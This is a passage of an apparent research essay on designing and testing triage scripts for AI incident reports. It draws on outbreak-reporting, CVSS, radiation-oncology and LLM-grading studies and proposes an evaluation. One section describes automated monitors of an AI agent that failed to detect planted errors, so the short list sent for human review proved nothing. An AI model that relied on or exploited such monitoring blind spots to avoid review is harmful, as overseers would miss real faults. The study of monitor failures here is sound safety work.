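The experts could not settle on an answer for the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. On the four harmless events, the officials did about as well as they would have by guessing. They did much better on the five events that needed reporting, though agreement was never above 91%. One of those five was a case of wild polio, which countries must report without asking the four questions. An always-escalate trigger like this only works if people remember it, and at least 9% of the offices did not give the right answer on polio.

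The officials also departed from the two-of-four rule in 15% of assessments, making a decision that didn't follow from their own four answers, and 64% of the offices did this at least once. Having software work out the result would not have improved the decisions. When Haustein and colleagues applied the rule strictly to the officials' answers, the typical office correctly dismissed one of the four harmless events instead of two, and caught no significantly larger share of the reportable ones. The officials had been using their judgment to correct for questions that were too easy to answer with a yes.

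The questions caused most of the disagreement. Officials agreed that heavy arsenic contamination of water was serious, but disagreed about whether a moderate rise in dengue fever was. Half of the most divided answers were about a "significant" risk of international spread. Haustein and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and more specific criteria.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the answers were right in hindsight. An investigator applied the four questions to 175 real events, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts who didn't know the investigator's decisions then judged how each event had turned out. The rule flagged 44 of the 46 events of international concern, a sensitivity of 96%, but also 80 of the other 129, a specificity of 38%. Only 35% of the flagged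 events were of international concern.

The investigator and the experts agreed about travel and trade restrictions for 96% of events and about international spread for 81%, but about seriousness for only 50%. This supports asking AI incident reporters what happened and leaving the word "serious" out of the script, as the draft does. But only one investigator applied the rule, so the study can't show how much the results depend on who applies it.

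### Software flaws

Security analysts grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer eight questions, such as whether an attacker needs a password, and a published formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10 and a level from "none" to "critical". CVSS looks a lot like a dispatch script, except that analysts have the technical details and time to think.

For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score common types of flaw. Most found the descriptions clear. One of the eight CVSS questions asks whether the damage can spread beyond the security boundary of the faulty component. For every flaw where the researchers examined this question, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes.

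Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings from the first time. Two call-takers may therefore disagree even if neither is careless or badly trained.

The official guides answered some of the disputed questions, but 30% of the participants had never read the guides. People who knew what the guides say scored better, but years of experience made no difference. A formula can't make grades consistent if people adjust their answers to get the result they want, as some participants did. One thought that a minor weakness deserved a low score, and admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to get one.

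Raters can agree closely when their rulebook has been tested and revised first. For *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), two raters sorted about a fifth of 156 service failures into four technical causes, compared their answers and rewrote the rules where they had disagreed. When the researchers later had 31 of the incidents labelled a second time, the kappa was 0.89. The raters were engineers naming the cause of a technical fault, which is easier than judging harm from a stranger's message, but any script could be tested and revised in the same way.

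### Machines that grade reports

A reporting office might want a machine to do the first sort. Hospitals want this too, because reading error reports takes up experienced staff's time. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used 7,094 reports from an American radiation oncology department, where a weekly panel had scored each one from 0 to 4. They trained two models to pick out the reports scored 3 or 4: a simple statistical model based on word counts, and BlueBERT, a small language model trained on medical text. They then tested both on SAFRON, an international collection with 571 graded reports.

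The results below are areas under the curve, the measure used for Quebec's priorities, on which guessing would score 0.5.

| | Own department | SAFRON |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| BlueBERT | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| BlueBERT, also trained on SAFRON reports | 0.79 | 0.78 |

On reports from outside the department, the first model did worse than guessing and the second barely better. A few hundred local reports fixed most of the problem. Differences in grading may have caused more of the drop than differences in vocabulary. The department scored how bad a near miss could have been, while SAFRON used six named levels that the researchers had to convert. A model trained on one developer's complaints could fail at a public office for the same reason, and nobody would notice unless the office checked the model against its own cases.

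The department's staff were not very consistent either. In an earlier study there, their agreement on severity was 0.376 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that allows for many raters. Individual employees scored 0.81 against the panel on 59 reports edited for clarity, and the three models scored between 0.74 and 0.85. Beidler and colleagues also show that an office misses more severe reports when it limits alerts. The adapted model found 18 of the 39 severe reports in the SAFRON test set when it flagged a fifth of the set, and 31 when it flagged half.

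General-purpose language models need no such training, but those tested in *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) often scored reports too high. Eight models, most of them well behind today's best, graded 240 reports from people who look for software flaws in return for rewards. The best result matched the agreed level in 49.6% of cases, compared with 39.2% for always answering "medium". Every combination of model and prompt scored at least 45% of the reports too high, and one did so for 91%. Given one worked example, no model correctly graded more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

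Feng and colleagues trace this to the way people write reports. When someone wrote that a flaw "could lead to" a takeover, models tended to treat the takeover as a fact. They also assumed the worst case when a report left out details. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, similarly inferred a full account takeover from a report about changing an account's email address without a password, though the reporter had never claimed one.

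Assuming the worst is not always a fault. Emergency call-takers do it when a patient's breathing is in doubt, but the script's writers chose where to apply that rule. A model that assumes the worst everywhere, without flagging it, would push nearly every report to the top.

Having several models vote may not help much. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three models given the same written definitions were unanimous more often than three people. But models can also agree on a wrong answer. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, had several models score more than 31,000 software flaws and found that they tended to get the same ones wrong. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), a reviewer sorted 1,200 incidents by type without seeing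 the models' consensus, and the reviewer's labels differed from it 75% of the time. In the final labels, the reviewer overruled the models on 553 incidents, or 46%. The reviewer had apparently switched to the models' answer in several hundred cases, and it is impossible to say how often the reviewer was persuaded rather than deferring to the models.

### Perfectly consistent rules

Fixed rules avoid disagreement altogether. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) sorts the failures of AI agents into four levels adapted from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard.

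| Level | Consequence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| L1, catastrophic | The whole process can't be trusted | Stop and escalate immediately |
| L2, critical | Results are materially wrong or miss something significant | A person reviews before anyone relies on them |
| L3, marginal | Results are degraded but usable | Periodic sampling |
| L4, negligible | Hardly any effect | Automatic handling |

This approach was tested on 220 runs of an early-stage system that checks accounting documents. Automated monitors looked for anomalies, and rules set each finding's level according to its type. The rules sent 243 L2 findings to people and left 10,210 L3 findings to automated tracking, so people had to look at about one finding in 43.

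The same finding will always get the same level, but that level may be wrong. The monitors' results for documents in which the researchers had planted errors looked no different from those for clean documents. Boston and colleagues conclude that defects in how the system was put together hid the smaller errors. The short list for human review is therefore no evidence that the other 10,210 findings were harmless.

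### Alerts during the call

In a Copenhagen trial that Blomberg and colleagues published in 2021, software analysed emergency calls and flagged possible cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for a random half of the flagged calls. They recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The software alone had found more arrests than dispatchers did, so its advantage was probably lost between the alert and the dispatcher's decision. The technology is now dated, because that software could only flag calls, whereas a current language model could hold the conversation itself.

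### Is a script still useful if a model can ask anything?

MPDS exists largely because call-takers lack medical training. A capable language model can draw on a good deal of medical and computer security knowledge, use the reporter's language and follow up an odd remark, such as that the caller's wife "fell" while doing the dishes. Making it read out six fixed questions would therefore seem wasteful.

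None of the machine graders above questioned anyone, so there is no direct evidence on this. Their mistakes do suggest that some parts of a script would still be worth keeping, such as a fixed set of facts to establish, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. Feng and colleagues tried this on four reports by separating what had demonstrably happened from what the reporter said might follow, and listing what was still unknown. Opus 5.5 then lowered its score for the email flaw from 6.1 to 4.2, which is closer to one of the two published scores (3.5) but further from the other (8.1).

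The other part is the rule that turns answers into a code. Models can answer each question and then write down a result that doesn't follow from the answers. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) found that the score an untrained small model wrote matched its own answers for only 3.4% of flaws. Calculating the level from those answers raised the share of correct levels from 20.8% to 43.5%. But the average error in the scores rose from 1.58 to 2.08 points, so the scores the model wrote held some information that its answers had lost. The health officials' overrides also suggest that an overall judgment can include information that the answers miss. Larger models write fewer results that don't match their answers, but calculating the code also lets anyone see which answer produced it.

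A reasonable arrangement would let the model ask any questions in any order, as long as it ends with an answer to every required question and the reporter's words supporting each answer. Software would then work out the code from those answers. The model could raise the response speed if something seemed wrong, as a human call-taker may under MPDS, but would have to say why.

### Testing the draft protocol

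The draft in the previous section needs its own test, which could be modelled on the studies above. The numbers here are a proposal.

Researchers would collect 300 written reports, about 100 of them serious, and leave in the spelling mistakes and rambling. They would change names and details so that neither human graders nor language models could recognise a famous case. Edelstein and colleagues had this problem because they could not hide well-known outbreaks from their investigator.

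They would then recruit 180 people without technical or medical training and assign them at random to two groups. Everyone would get the same short explanation of the four speeds and five kinds of expertise, and the same amount of practice. One group would also get the script. Each person would grade ten reports, so every report would get three grades with the script and three without. Ten reports per person is about the limit, since experienced analysts in a pilot for Wunder's study felt drained after scoring ten flaws.

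Seven experts would grade the same reports independently, and an answer would count as correct if at least five of them agreed on it. The researchers should publish the reports that split the panel instead of dropping them, because failing to settle a question that experts dispute isn't a flaw in the script.

The main result would be the share of serious reports that each group graded too low. The researchers would also compare agreement within each group, using weighted kappa for speed and ordinary kappa for expertise, which has no natural order. If the script raised agreement but not the share of correct grades, the added agreement would come from people making the same mistakes.

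Written reports can't test the questions properly, because the graders have nobody to ask. In a second round, actors would play the reporters over the phone, as in the Swedish comparison of dispatch guidelines, and would reveal facts from a sheet only if asked. The researchers could compare a person using the script, a language model free to choose its own questions, and a language model that has to fill in the script's answers.

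The final step is to grade the reports again after an investigation. Separate assessors, who haven't seen the first grades, would decide from the findings how urgent each case had really been. This would be slow. The average reporting delay was 170 days among the self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues analysed, and some investigations will never finish. If a grade matches the panel's but not the findings, the report was misleading but was read fairly, which is how Scott and Clawson defend many overtriaged calls. If most errors were of that kind, the office would need better ways to check facts, and rewriting the questions would achieve little.

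### When serious reports are rare

A test with 100 serious reports out of 300 would make the script look much better than it would in use. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports, 20 of them serious, and its script performs as well as Quebec's dispatch priorities, with a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 25%.

| | Serious | Not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 735 | 754 |
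| Not flagged | 1 | 245 | 246 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The office would flag 754 reports to find 19 serious ones, so 97.5% of the flags would be false alarms. If a duty officer took 15 minutes to review each flagged report, the office would spend 184 hours on reports that could have waited. Officers would also learn from experience that flags are almost always false alarms, which could lead them to overlook the serious reports.

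A second reviewer with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each would keep 17 of the 19 serious reports and about 74 of the 735 others. Nearly one flag in five would then be real, but two more serious cases would be missed. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if both read the same alarming message, and more doubtful if both are language models. A reviewer who phones the reporter or looks at the logs has new information, and is more likely to be wrong about different cases from the first reviewer.

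An ordinary sample would contain too few serious reports to measure sensitivity precisely. Among 1,000 typical reports, the researchers would find about 20 serious ones, and a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. With 100 serious reports, the uncertainty would fall to about six points. The researchers should therefore include extra serious reports, then recalculate the share of false alarms for the mix of reports the office actually receives.

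### Keeping the script honest

A script that passes its test will still go out of date. Beidler and colleagues blame part of their models' errors on grades that drifted over nine years as staff, equipment and procedures changed.

Ambulance services that use MPDS have reviewers listen to recorded calls and score whether the call-taker followed the protocol. An AI office could do the same with a random sample of reports. It should also review every report that was later given a faster response, since the first grading probably underrated its urgency. Reviewers need checking too, because even experienced ones disagree about which protocol fits. The simplest check is to have two of them score some of the same calls and calculate kappa, a measure of how much they agree beyond chance.

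MPDS dispatchers have to renew their certification every two years. The evidence on CVSS suggests that renewal should test knowledge of the rules, not just count years of service. Health officials with more practice in applying the outbreak rules agreed more closely with the experts, but a call-taker who sees one serious report in 50 will get little practice with serious ones. The office could add invented reports to the queue for practice, provided that the duty officer knows they are invented before phoning anyone. A language model needs retesting whenever its supplier updates it. MIT plans to set aside some incidents that people have graded and use them to recheck its tracker after each change.

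Changes to MPDS go through formal proposals to a central body, which keeps codes comparable between cities, but version 14 took more than seven years. An office for AI reports couldn't wait that long to add a question about a new kind of product. It could accept proposals from anyone, test each change on a fixed set of old reports, and publish which grades would change. Each code should include the script's version number, because otherwise the effect of a new question could be mistaken for a sudden rise in incidents.

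MPDS is a commercial product that services license, so outsiders can't freely read or alter its full text. The CVSS formula and guides are public. A public script seems better for AI incidents, because developers, regulators and database maintainers would all have to use the same questions, and researchers could look for faults without needing permission.

If the script is public, people can also learn which answers bring the fastest response. Feng and colleagues warn that a structured form shows reporters who earn more for severe flaws exactly where to exaggerate. Someone reporting a chatbot may want revenge on its maker, or may be a competitor who wants it switched off. Developers have a reason to play incidents down, and could answer that a system has stopped when nobody has checked.

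Keeping the questions secret would offer little protection, since anyone could learn them by filing a few reports. It would be better to require more evidence for more disruptive actions. A phone call to the person on duty needs no proof. Before a company suspends an app that thousands of patients rely on, someone should confirm the screenshot or find a second case. When a developer says the danger is over, the office should ask for a log. The office should also record which reports turned out to be false, without penalising people who were honestly mistaken, because a worried sister who fears getting into trouble may not call.
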